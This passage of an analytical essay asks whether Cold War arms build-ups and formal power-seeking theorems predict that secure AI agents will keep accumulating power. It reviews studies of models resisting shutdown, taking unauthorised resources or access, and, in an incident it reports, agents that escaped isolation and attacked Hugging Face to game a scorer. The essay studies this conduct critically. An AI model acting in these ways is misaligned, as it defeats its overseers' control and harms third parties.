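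The models' training texts also include a great deal about the Cold War and nuclear strategy, and Payne's two leaders are recognisable versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev. A model that behaves like a superpower may be repeating what people wrote about superpowers, so its behaviour is not an independent test of the theory. Payne replies that the models kept their distinctive styles whichever side they played, and that they used nuclear weapons far more readily than real governments did. It is therefore unlikely that the models were simply imitating Cold War leaders, but they could still be drawing on the strategists, who were much more willing to discuss limited nuclear war than leaders were to wage it.

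It is also unclear whether the games show the models' own goals or those of the leaders they were told to play. Payne told the player of Beta that its leader was unpredictable, cunning and dramatic. In one game, Claude justified a move by its "unpredictable reputation", which fits the assigned role and so does not show that Claude itself wants power.

### Earlier and later tests

In the best-known earlier experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run invented nations in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, with sudden, unpredictable jumps. Some fell into arms races, which in rare cases ended with nuclear weapons. Arms races are closer to accumulation than a crisis is, but nations in an arms race have a reason to feel threatened. The models tested are also several generations old now.

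No one seems to have published a rerun of Payne's game. The nearest follow-up, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), asked models for advice on single decisions. It used 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 questions, and put each question to eight models five times. In a crisis, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but making nuclear threats in 8 to 22%.

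The gap between this result and Payne's 95% could come partly from the number of chances each game offers to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns, with two players choosing on each. If every choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include at least one use. The rewards for escalation, the different models and the pressure of an opponent's earlier moves may explain the rest of the gap.

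The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, so a single game or answer is a poor guide to what a model tends to do. Averaged across the models, a nuclear threat or strike was recommended 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Language may also matter, since *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. An agent with a settled goal of gathering power should not change its advice so easily.

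Two of the benchmark's other topics are closer to the accumulation of power. In one, Jensen and colleagues asked whether a country without nuclear weapons should pursue them, and every model advised against it at least 99% of the time. If the models simply favoured whatever brought more power, they should sometimes have advised a country to pursue them. But the models may have learned that advising against nuclear weapons is the acceptable answer, and a model that advises a country not to gain power might still seek power for itself.

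On arms control, several of the same models leaned the other way. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese model GLM-4.7 advised against cooperating with limits about 70% of the time. The models could only recommend cooperating or refusing, which probably exaggerated the refusals. In a smaller test that allowed other answers, models rejected both options in 14 of 24 responses, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions.

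Testing directly whether artificial agents keep accumulating weapons once they are secure would require a different game. Each side's retaliation would have to be certain, arsenals would have to be able to grow, and players would have to give up something else they valued for every new weapon. The setting should not resemble the Cold War, and the players' goals should vary widely. A player that built fewer weapons once its retaliation was certain would be behaving as defensive realists expect. If players with very different goals kept building, that would be evidence from artificial agents for the accumulation hypothesis.

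## What do the formal power-seeking results establish?

The power-seeking theorems apply only to agents that fit their assumptions. They therefore bear on the accumulation hypothesis only if those assumptions can hold for an agent whose survival is assured.

### Power as an average over goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved the best-known of these results. It models the agent's surroundings as a finite set of states, such as all the possible positions in a board game. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the next state or the probability of each possible next state. Every state has a reward, a number for how much the agent values it, so a different list of rewards represents a different goal.

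The agent also discounts future rewards. A reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its full value, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, a reward two steps away counts for a quarter of its value, and if γ is 0.99, it counts for 98%, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if the agent earns the highest possible discounted total by following it.

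Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure the power of a state by how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible lists of rewards:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, γ, R) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, R is a list of rewards, and V* is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward of the starting state, because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining total into an average per step. Without this factor, power would grow without limit as the agent became more patient.

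### Shutdown or the room

In a small example, an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room. From the room it can reach one of three permanent outcomes, A, B or C.

Suppose first that each reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The shutdown state then has a power of 1/2, the average value of a single reward. The room has a power of 3/4, the average value of the highest of three rewards, so entering the room is the power-seeking choice.

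Suppose that shutdown, A, B and C have the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and that the room gives no reward. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders.

| Reward for shutdown | Number of orders | Best choice for a patient agent | Best choice if γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | Shut down | Shut down |
| 2 | 6 | Enter the room | Shut down |
| 1 | 6 | Enter the room | Enter the room |
| 0 | 6 | Enter the room | Enter the room |

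For a patient agent, shutdown is best in 6 of the 24 orders. Patience matters because going through the room delays the lasting reward by a step. With these rewards, an agent is patient enough if its γ is above 2/3, but at γ = 0.5 shutdown is best in 12 of the orders.

The agent avoids shutdown in 18 orders only because it ranks another outcome highest. It has no fear of shutdown and places no special value on staying on.

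### What "most" means

The main theorem is about a perfectly patient agent, which cares only about its long-run average reward. Suppose the agent can end up in either of two separate groups of lasting outcomes, and the larger group contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that relabelling some outcomes would turn the smaller group into part of the larger. For most lists of rewards, ending up in the larger group is at least as good as ending up in the smaller. In the small case, the larger group is A, B and C, and the smaller is shutdown alone.

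Turner and colleagues use "most" in a special sense. They start with any list of rewards and consider every way of reassigning the same numbers to the states. The theorem guarantees that the larger group contains the best outcome under at least as many of these reassignments as the smaller group does. The two counts may be equal, as they would be if the room led to a single outcome.

"Most" is therefore a count of reassignments, not a probability. In the small case, the chance that an agent shuts down is one quarter only if all 24 orders are equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reassignments may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards.

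One example is Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. In one position, a player who goes left dies at once, while the other directions lead to thousands of lasting outcomes. Most ways of assigning rewards to these outcomes therefore favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

The theorem does not involve taking resources from anyone. In their discussion, Turner and colleagues "conjecture" that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but they do not prove it. This conjecture is the part of the paper that most resembles an arms race. They add that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking agents disempower others. Their model can include a rival only as a fixed part of the environment, like a Pac-Man ghost, and not as an agent that chooses how to respond.

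### If shutdown is impossible

If an agent's survival is assured, we can remove shutdown from the small case. The agent is then in the room with A, B and C. Each is best in a third of the orders, so the theorem gives no reason to expect one more than another.

The theorem applies again if the secure agent must choose between more and fewer lasting outcomes. Suppose signing a permanent treaty leads to A, while refusing leaves B and C open. Refusing is then best in two thirds of the orders. This gives the accumulation hypothesis some support, because it suggests that secure agents will often avoid commitments they can't undo. But the same reasoning favours more weapons only if they make new outcomes possible. If Waltz was right that force comparisons are irrelevant once both sides can retaliate, another thousand warheads wouldn't make any new outcomes possible.

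In the small case, the agent also gives up power when it moves to its favourite outcome. Its power is 3/4 in the room but drops to 1/2 at that outcome, where it stays. Power is useful to the agent as a means to a goal, so a goal it can reach once and for all gives it no reason to keep accumulating power. Endless accumulation would need a different kind of goal, like that of Bostrom's paperclip maker, which can always become a little more certain of its count.

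### Agents that don't choose perfectly

Real AI systems rarely act optimally, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its settings, such as the rewards developers use in training, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

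If every setting that leads to the smaller set has n variants that lead to the larger one, and no two settings share a variant, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set. In the small case, shutdown is best in 6 orders. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of A, B or C gives three variants of each, and these variants make up the other 18 orders.

The procedure doesn't have to be intelligent. One example ignores its settings and picks an outcome at random. But the theorem doesn't hold for a "stubborn" procedure that always makes the same choice. An air force that asked for more bombers whatever its government wanted would be stubborn in this sense, so the theorem would not apply to its growth.

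Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better training methods are more retargetable. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player collects treasure and avoids traps. An early learning algorithm, DQN, never found its way out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could make it leave. An algorithm that explored further would find a sword in another room. If it stayed in the first room for the key, its designers could make it leave by swapping the rewards for the key and the sword.

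They conclude that AI systems may start to seek power once competent enough to find ways of getting it, but describe part of this argument as speculation. They also say they have not proved that anyone will build such systems. Like the original theorem, their result requires that more power open up more outcomes, which limits how far it applies to a secure agent.

### Agents shaped by training

Developers don't pick an AI system's goals at random from all possible goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore consider only goals compatible with training, meaning those for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. Their example is the game CoinRun, where the coin is always at the end of the level during training. An agent that wants the coin and one that wants to reach the end behave identically as long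 as the coin stays there.

Suppose the trained agent enters a situation where it can shut down and every state it can reach is new. Training did not constrain the rewards of these states, so we can swap those rewards and still have goals that fit the training. If the agent is patient enough and can reach n states and keep returning to them, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown. With three such states, this minimum is three quarters, as in the small case.

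The true share can be much higher, because Krakovna and Kramar count the reward for shutdown only once, while the agent can collect other rewards repeatedly. Under that rule, a patient agent with the rewards 0 to 3 would never shut down, since receiving 2 forever is worth more than 3 once. So an agent's willingness to shut down depends partly on how the modeller represents shutdown.

Krakovna and Kramar call their assumptions simplifying and would like others to relax them. The most important is that the agent's goal is a random one among those compatible with its training. This rules out the agent carrying a habit of accepting shutdown into new situations, which we might otherwise expect if developers had often rewarded it for doing so.

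Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, came to reject inferences of this kind and called his own two papers "irrelevant counting arguments". He repeats other critics' example of a neural network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible sums of four-digit numbers. Nearly every rule that fits those 992 sums gives wrong answers to the rest. Someone who counted rules would therefore expect the network to fail on new sums, yet networks do learn to add. Training strongly favours some of the rules that fit the data, and counting them doesn't show which.

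This criticism shows that the three-quarters figure is a share of possible goals, and that nobody knows how it relates to the goals that training produces, so trained agents may still resist shutdown. The result is also only about shutdown, so it has no implications for an agent that nobody can shut down.

### More options, but more left to chance

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow tests instrumental convergence with ordinary decision theory. He supposes that an agent's basic desires are random and asks which choices it would tend to make. He finds three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe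 is the default outcome of superintelligent AI.

An agent with random desires tends to favour certain outcomes over gambles. In a hypothetical example, an agent can have A for sure, B for sure, or a coin toss between C and D, and it values each of the four at a random number from 0 to 1. The coin toss is worth the average of C and D, which is less likely to be very high than a single value. The coin toss is therefore the best option only 7/24 (29%) of the time, while A and B are each best about 35% of the time.

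Two of the biases can conflict when an agent considers seeking power. In a reply to readers of a draft, Gallow explained that one favours seeking power because more plans begin that way, while the other counts against it because those plans leave more to chance. He had "no idea" which bias would be stronger in a given decision.

The two biases also conflict for a secure superpower. A new weapon gives its leaders more options, but it may also provoke a response they can't predict. If the weapon made retaliation more certain, both biases might favour building it. But the state would then be trying to become more secure, and the accumulation hypothesis is about states that are already secure.

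### Useful, pursued, and pursued how far?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, responds mainly to the argument that Carlsmith set out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He distinguishes three claims that writers on AI risk often run together:

- Some things would help a wide range of agents to achieve their goals.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.
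- They are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The first claim can be true when the second is false, much as with Carlsmith's employee. Thorstad has many uses for money, but he has scruples and would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The third claim is much stronger than the second. Most people want to be paid and few would rob a bank, but hardly anyone wants to rule the world.

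A defender of the theorems can reply that an agent's rewards are supposed to include everything it values. Thorstad's scruples would lower his reward for robbing the bank, so his optimal policy would be not to rob it. This removes the difference between what is useful to an agent and what it pursues, but the result then depends on how common such scruples are, which we can't learn by counting reassignments of rewards.

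For secure states, the important distinction is between pursuing power and pursuing it very far. Britain and the United States both sought nuclear weapons, but Britain's arsenal levelled off at a small fraction of the American total. A theorem about which of two positions an agent would choose doesn't show how much power the agent would seek before stopping.

Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown is the wrong thing to prove. Shutdown avoidance would explain why an AI system already trying to disempower humanity would be hard to stop, but not why it would try. Turner and colleagues' conjecture about resources could explain why, but it would need its own proof.

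His most striking objection is the Dreamland Problem. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything outside it, and the theorem then implies that most lists of rewards favour entering Dreamland.

In the small case, if we replace shutdown with nine dream states that can each last forever, and give these and A, B and C twelve different rewards, a dream state has the highest reward in 9/12 (75%) of the possible reward orders. The agent accepted shutdown in a quarter of the orders, but now accepts something just as harmless in three quarters because we described inactivity in more detail.

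Defenders of the theorem have two answers, and Thorstad thinks both create problems for them. They can accept that agents would enter Dreamland, in which case developers have an easy way to make them safe. Or they can say that a sensible agent would see that the dream states are all alike and value them alike. The second answer is more plausible, but it means we can no longer predict what the agent will do from the number of states. Repairing the argument would require counting only the differences that matter to the agent, and we can't do that without some knowledge of its goals.

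Thorstad's last objection is that swapping an agent's values reveals little about what it will do. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime either. He expects capable AI systems, trained on broad data, to learn reasonable values in a similar way.

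Part of his evidence is that OpenAI's GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours for research when told to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. This is weak evidence because a model may answer a question correctly and still behave differently during a long task. But the objection to counting doesn't depend on how well current models behave.

### Tarsney's partial defence

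In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to preserve what is true in instrumental convergence. He leaves out step-by-step rewards and lets an agent rank final outcomes in any order. Each position the agent could be in lets it choose among certain lotteries, which assign probabilities to the outcomes. A position gives more power if it offers a wider range of lotteries.

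He then imagines a random agent, whose goals come from a process that favours no outcome over another. The table shows how this agent chooses under each of four definitions of power.

| Definition | The stronger position | A random agent offered both |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Offers every lottery the weaker one does, and others | Is more likely than not to choose it |
| Interiority | Extends the weaker one's range in every direction | Almost certainly chooses it |
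| Permuted inclusion | Satisfies inclusion after some outcomes swap labels | Is at least as likely to choose it |
| Permuted interiority | Satisfies interiority after some outcomes swap labels | Is more likely than not to choose it |

Survival usually passes the first test, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery over outcomes, and a surviving agent could normally get the same one by doing nothing. This part of the result adds nothing more about an agent whose survival is assured, though that agent might still want information or money.

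Gallow objects that if power just means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then it is trivial that power is useful. Tarsney replies that his own results are elementary but not empty. Under the interiority definition, for example, any agent that cares about outcomes at all will accept some small risk of a bad outcome in exchange for a stronger position.

He concedes that real choices almost never meet the first two definitions, because gaining one option usually means losing another. A government that could have more missiles without any cost or reaction from its rival would be in a stronger position by the first definition, but no superpower had that choice. Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents tend to choose. Here is his example with four outcomes:

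- One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely.
- The other lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

Neither position is more powerful for every agent. If three of the four outcomes are worth 1 to the agent and the fourth is worth 0, it prefers the position that lets it rule out an outcome. Ruling out the bad one gives it an average of 1, against 5/6 from raising the probability of a good one. If only one outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, it prefers the position that lets it raise an outcome's probability. Raising the good one gives it an average of 1/2, against 1/3 from ruling out a bad one.

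A secure second strike is more like the first kind of power, since it lets a state nearly rule out being conquered. Leaders who mainly wanted to avoid conquest could reasonably stop there, but those who wanted something specific, such as a friendly government in a disputed country, might also want another kind of power. The theorem can't show which kind of leader is more common.

### Does mutual assured destruction put absolute power out of reach?

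Tarsney thinks convergence is a better guide to agents with a good chance of absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent, whatever its goals, could be in a better position than having absolute power, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. He thinks convergence may be little help in predicting what agents will do in a world of many powers, where seeking power is risky and even the strongest can't hope for absolute power.

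He doesn't discuss nuclear rivals, but his condition doesn't seem to hold under mutual assured destruction, because neither superpower could impose an outcome that the other considered worse than nuclear war. Suppose absolute power is worth 1 to a state, ruin is worth 0 and the stalemate is worth 0.6. Trying for absolute power is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60%. If the rival's second strike limits that chance to 5%, the attempt makes sense only for a state that finds the stalemate almost as bad as ruin.

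The rival's second strike removes Tarsney's condition. A state's own second strike protects it but doesn't limit what it can do to others. By the usual dating, the United States had a secure second strike several years before the Soviet Union did, and in those years it was closer to meeting the condition than either state was later. An artificial agent that nobody could destroy, and that had no rival able to retaliate, would be closer still. Tarsney's result supports the accumulation hypothesis much more strongly for such an agent than for a superpower in a stalemate.

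Mutual assured destruction may also not last, as Lieber and Press argue. A state might then spend money on weapons that could end the stalemate, without attacking anyone now. On the same assumed figures, a programme with a 5% chance of leading safely to absolute power has an expected gain of 0.05 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.02, so a state should fund it if it costs less than that. But if the programme also brings a 4% chance of a ruinous war, the expected loss is 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024, which is more than the gain, so the state would do better not to start it.

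## How should the history and the theorems be weighed together?

If the proof of a power-seeking theorem is sound, its conclusion holds for every agent that fits the assumptions, and it would still hold if the superpowers had stopped at a hundred warheads each. The Cold War can only provide evidence about whether real agents fit those assumptions and whether they act on the incentive that the theorem identifies.

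Carpenters rely on the same division when they check whether a corner is square. They mark one wall three feet from the corner and the other wall four feet from it, then measure between the marks. If the distance is five feet, the corner is square. If it is five feet two inches, they conclude that the wall is off, not that the geometry is wrong.

### What each leaves out

The theorems leave out what real agents want. Thorstad calls their counts of reassigned rewards "motivationally inert" and thinks predicting behaviour also requires assumptions about how a system is built, how well it can learn values and what environment it trains in.

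Tarsney's more general results still assume that agents always take the option with the highest expected value. Defenders of this assumption say that any other agent would be vulnerable to sure losses, so training or competition would eliminate such agents, but Tarsney is sceptical. Observations of how agents choose could help test the assumption. McGinnis and Williams, for instance, found that American and Soviet policies were close to those of single rational actors, but an AI system might choose quite differently from those two governments.

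The history doesn't cover artificial minds. According to Tarsney, the argument for danger also requires that an AI system's intelligence doesn't determine what it wants, and that developers can't be confident they have removed an unwanted tendency before they release the system. He isn't sure how much weight the whole argument deserves, because aligning AI may turn out not to be hard. Evidence from the Cold War has no bearing on how hard it will be.

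### Three ways to combine them

The superpowers' arsenals can't add anything to a sound proof, but they could be evidence that the theorem's conditions hold outside mathematics. They would be if the theorem predicted that a secure superpower keeps building, which it does only if more warheads open up new outcomes. Anyone who claims that they do has to explain why France levelled off at a few hundred. If the theorem is compatible with both the superpowers' arsenals and France's, neither shows that it applies to states.

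A more modest proposal is that the theorems raise the prior probability of one explanation of the arsenals, without changing how strongly the historical records support it. Suppose a historian gives a probability of 20% to the view that the United States kept improving its forces because power served its many goals, and the theorems persuade her to raise this to 30%. Suppose also that the records are 1.5 times as likely if the view is correct as they are if it is wrong. After considering the records, she gives the view a probability of 39%, compared with 27% if she had not known the theorems.

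This use is legitimate, though the rise should probably be small, since historians already knew that power is useful. But it would be illegitimate for her to then argue that the arsenals, now that she has explained them, show that the theorem applies to states, and to raise her probability again for that reason. Using the same records a second time would take her from 39% to 49%, and a third time to 59%, without any new documents.

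The remaining proposal is to treat the theorem and the history as separate lines of support. They have separate origins, so a mistake in the proof would not affect the count of warheads, or vice versa. But they would reinforce each other fully only if they supported the same claim, and they support different steps in the argument. The theorem is about whether more power would serve an agent's goals, while the history is about whether agents act on that.

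Suppose there is a 90% chance that more power would serve a secure agent's goals, and a 40% chance that the agent would then keep gathering it. The chance of both is 36%. A perfect theorem that raised the 90% to 100% would raise the result to only 40%, while evidence that raised the 40% to 50% would raise it to 45%. Better theorems therefore add little if the doubt is mostly about what agents do. Multiplying the probabilities seems the right way to combine the theorems with the history, but the result is then limited mainly by the lower probability.

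### Counting the Cold War twice

The Cold War arsenals can't serve as a fresh test of structural realism if the Cold War is part of the reason for believing the theory. Realists developed it partly by studying great powers, and Mearsheimer's 2026 article covers their competition since 1800, which includes the Cold War. A reader who accepts Hendrycks's application of the theory to AI systems might therefore count the same evidence twice by adding the arsenals as independent confirmation, even though his argument doesn't rely on them.

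Suppose the Cold War evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so that a reader at even odds should move to 60%. A reader who first trusts realism because of the Cold War, and then counts the Cold War again as support for realism's prediction, multiplies the odds by 1.5 twice and wrongly arrives at 69%.

To avoid this, we can ask what would support realism if the Cold War had never happened. Realists would still have the reasoning from anarchy and the older rivalries between great powers. But no state before 1945 had a secure second strike, so those rivals had good reason to fear for their survival, and their behavior is poor evidence about what a state does once it is safe. The Cold War is most of the great-power evidence that realists have on that question, and we can count it only once.

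A formal model can hide the same problem. Poulshock chose his equations to reproduce what realists already believed about states, so their agreement with realism adds no evidence for it. The power-seeking theorems don't have this problem, because their proofs use no history.

### The example, completed

So far, the running example has treated the hypothesis as a claim about agents in general. Applying it to artificial agents requires one more number, q, the probability that the superpower case is relevant to them. If it isn't, a build-up is equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true of artificial agents.

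With service rivalry as a rival cause, the assumed probabilities of a build-up were 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.6 if it is false, a ratio of 1.5. Suppose, again for illustration, that the probability is 0.75 either way if the case doesn't bear on artificial agents. If q is 0.5, the probability of a build-up is:

- 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.825 if the hypothesis is true
- 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.675 if it is false

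The ratio is about 1.2, so someone who started at 50% moves to 55%. Without the rival cause, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 if the case bears on artificial agents, and both are 0.5 if it doesn't. The table uses these assumed figures to give the final probability for three values of q.

| q | With the rival cause | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 65% |
| 1 | 60% | 80% |

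Starting from even odds, each increase of 0.1 in q raises the reader's estimate by one percentage point if service rivalry may also explain the arsenals, and by three if it is ruled out. Historians could therefore triple the effect of the case by proving that service rivalry had nothing to do with the arsenals. But if q is only 0.2, even that proof would leave the reader at 56%, below the 60% that the weaker evidence gives when q is 1. The assumption about q matters most because it limits how far better historical evidence can move the estimate.

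Nobody can measure q, and it is probably lower for supervised systems than for ones that have escaped control. Doubt about whether the superpowers were secure weakens the evidence further. Suppose there is an even chance that the superpower was secure, and that an insecure one builds with probability 0.95 whether or not the hypothesis is true. With q at 0.5, the estimate then falls from 55% to about 52%.

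The starting probability affects the final figure even more, although it isn't part of the evidence. With the rival cause and a q of 0.5, the sceptic who began at 10% moves to 12%, and someone who began at 80% moves to 83%. They would still disagree about artificial agents about as much as before.

### From arguments to observations

Observing AI systems avoids much of the discount that q represents, but a few years ago there was little to observe. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found no public examples of misaligned power-seeking, in which an AI system tries to gain or keep power in ways its designers didn't intend because of problems with its objectives. There was already strong evidence of systems exploiting badly specified goals. In one boat-racing game, for example, an agent circled to hit targets for points and never finished the race.

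For power-seeking, Hadshar gave more weight to conceptual arguments and formal proofs. One of the six researchers interviewed for the review put the split at about 60% for such arguments and 40% for examples, but admitted to "pulling this out of the air a little bit". All six worked on existential risk from AI, and none was a sceptic. Because so few observations were available, there were few alternatives to an analogy with states.

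By 2025, researchers were running experiments, though mostly with proxies for power-seeking. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one in which models were told to shut down while working through maths problems. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. This looks like self-preservation, but it could also be confusion about which instruction took priority. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that follow-up analysis traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions.

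Their own benchmark gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which in most versions was useful but against the rules. In one task, the model had to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget and could take credits from another team without the required approval. The models took shortcuts of this kind in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none.

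The differences between versions of the tasks are more informative than the average shortcut rate. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues made the official route impossible, shortcuts rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Models took a permitted shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often when it was useless than when it was useful. Telling them that the task was critical made no difference. Usefulness therefore seems to influence what these models do, a link for which the Cold War offers only indirect evidence. But people had set the goal in each task, and the researchers caution that their results don't establish convergence across different final goals.

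*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) looked for power-seeking more directly. It had seven models act as system administrators on 2,800 tasks and checked whether each took more access or resources than its task required. Corrected for the automated judge's errors, the rates ranged from 0 to about 5.6% per model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, but some of its cases were due to confusion, such as starting work that nobody had yet assigned. Threatening the models with termination did not raise the average rate, which is slight evidence against fear as the explanation.

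Before that correction, the rate was 8.7% for tasks that took 16 to 20 steps and 1.0% for those that took five or fewer. Harder tasks may give a model more opportunities to overreach. Azarm and colleagues accept that even their longer tasks may have been too short for power-seeking to emerge, and suggest tests that last for days or weeks.

### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known example so far occurred while OpenAI was measuring its AI agents' hacking skills, not in a planned test of power-seeking. In July 2026, many of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged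 more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to join the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible to solve, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks and did it anyway. Hadshar could no longer write that there are no public examples of AI systems seeking unauthorised power, although it is still debatable whether the agents wanted power in any lasting sense.

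The agents kept seeking more access because of a threat that didn't exist, much as Americans built missiles to close a gap that didn't exist. They could already produce correct answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, and OpenAI had not set up any such check. So this is another case of agents that believed their position was unsafe, and we can learn little from it about what they would have done after succeeding. Activity fell towards the end, but by then many of the agents' runs had ended, and the attack had produced little that helped them with the scorer.

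Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave a graver assessment than the report's in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Speaking only for herself, she judged that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She was also struck by how often agents improved the group's capabilities with no particular benefit to their own tasks. Some agents volunteered for experiments that risked making them fail.

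This behaviour doesn't fit the usual picture of instrumental convergence, in which each agent protects its own ability to reach its goal. Perhaps the group is a better unit of analysis than the individual agent, just as the state may be a better unit than its agencies. Training may also explain the behaviour. One researcher told METR's investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with others in some cases, but the investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. A reader of Cotra's post suggested that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do so. If so, they sought power as a means, but only as far as one task required.

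The incident shares some of the superpowers' weaknesses as evidence. It attracted attention because it went so badly, so we can't infer from it how often agents behave this way. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single unreleased model, and they read one another's messages, so the 700 attackers are closer to one case than to 700. METR did not examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, and it had to rely heavily on error-prone AI agents to read the records. The two benchmarks are a better guide to frequency because they also count the runs in which nothing went wrong.

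### What the analogy can still add

Even mediocre evidence from AI systems can outweigh the evidence from the arsenals. Suppose a test gives a certain result with probability 0.6 if the accumulation hypothesis is true and 0.4 if it is false, which is the same ratio of 1.5. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance that today's systems are a fair guide to later ones (a q of 0.8), and that if they are not, the result has probability 0.5 whether or not the hypothesis is true. The probabilities then become 0.58 and 0.42, and someone who starts at even odds moves to 58% after seeing the result. With the arsenals, where q was 0.2, the same person moved to 52%. Researchers can also repeat a test on AI systems with one condition changed, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did with their shortcuts.

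We no longer need the analogy to tell whether artificial agents ever act on an incentive to gain access or resources. They sometimes do, at rates that depend heavily on the model and on whether an honest route is available. The simulated nuclear crises had already suggested that models differ too much to be treated as interchangeable, and the benchmarks support this. A single analogy for all artificial agents can't account for such differences.

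Researchers don't yet have direct evidence on the accumulation hypothesis itself. None of these systems had a secure position, years to act and room to keep growing. The benchmark tasks were short, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test they expected to fail. The superpowers did have years and room to grow, and one of them may have been secure for part of that time. Their history is still closer to the hypothesis in this one respect than anything researchers have observed in AI systems, and its value as evidence here depends on q.
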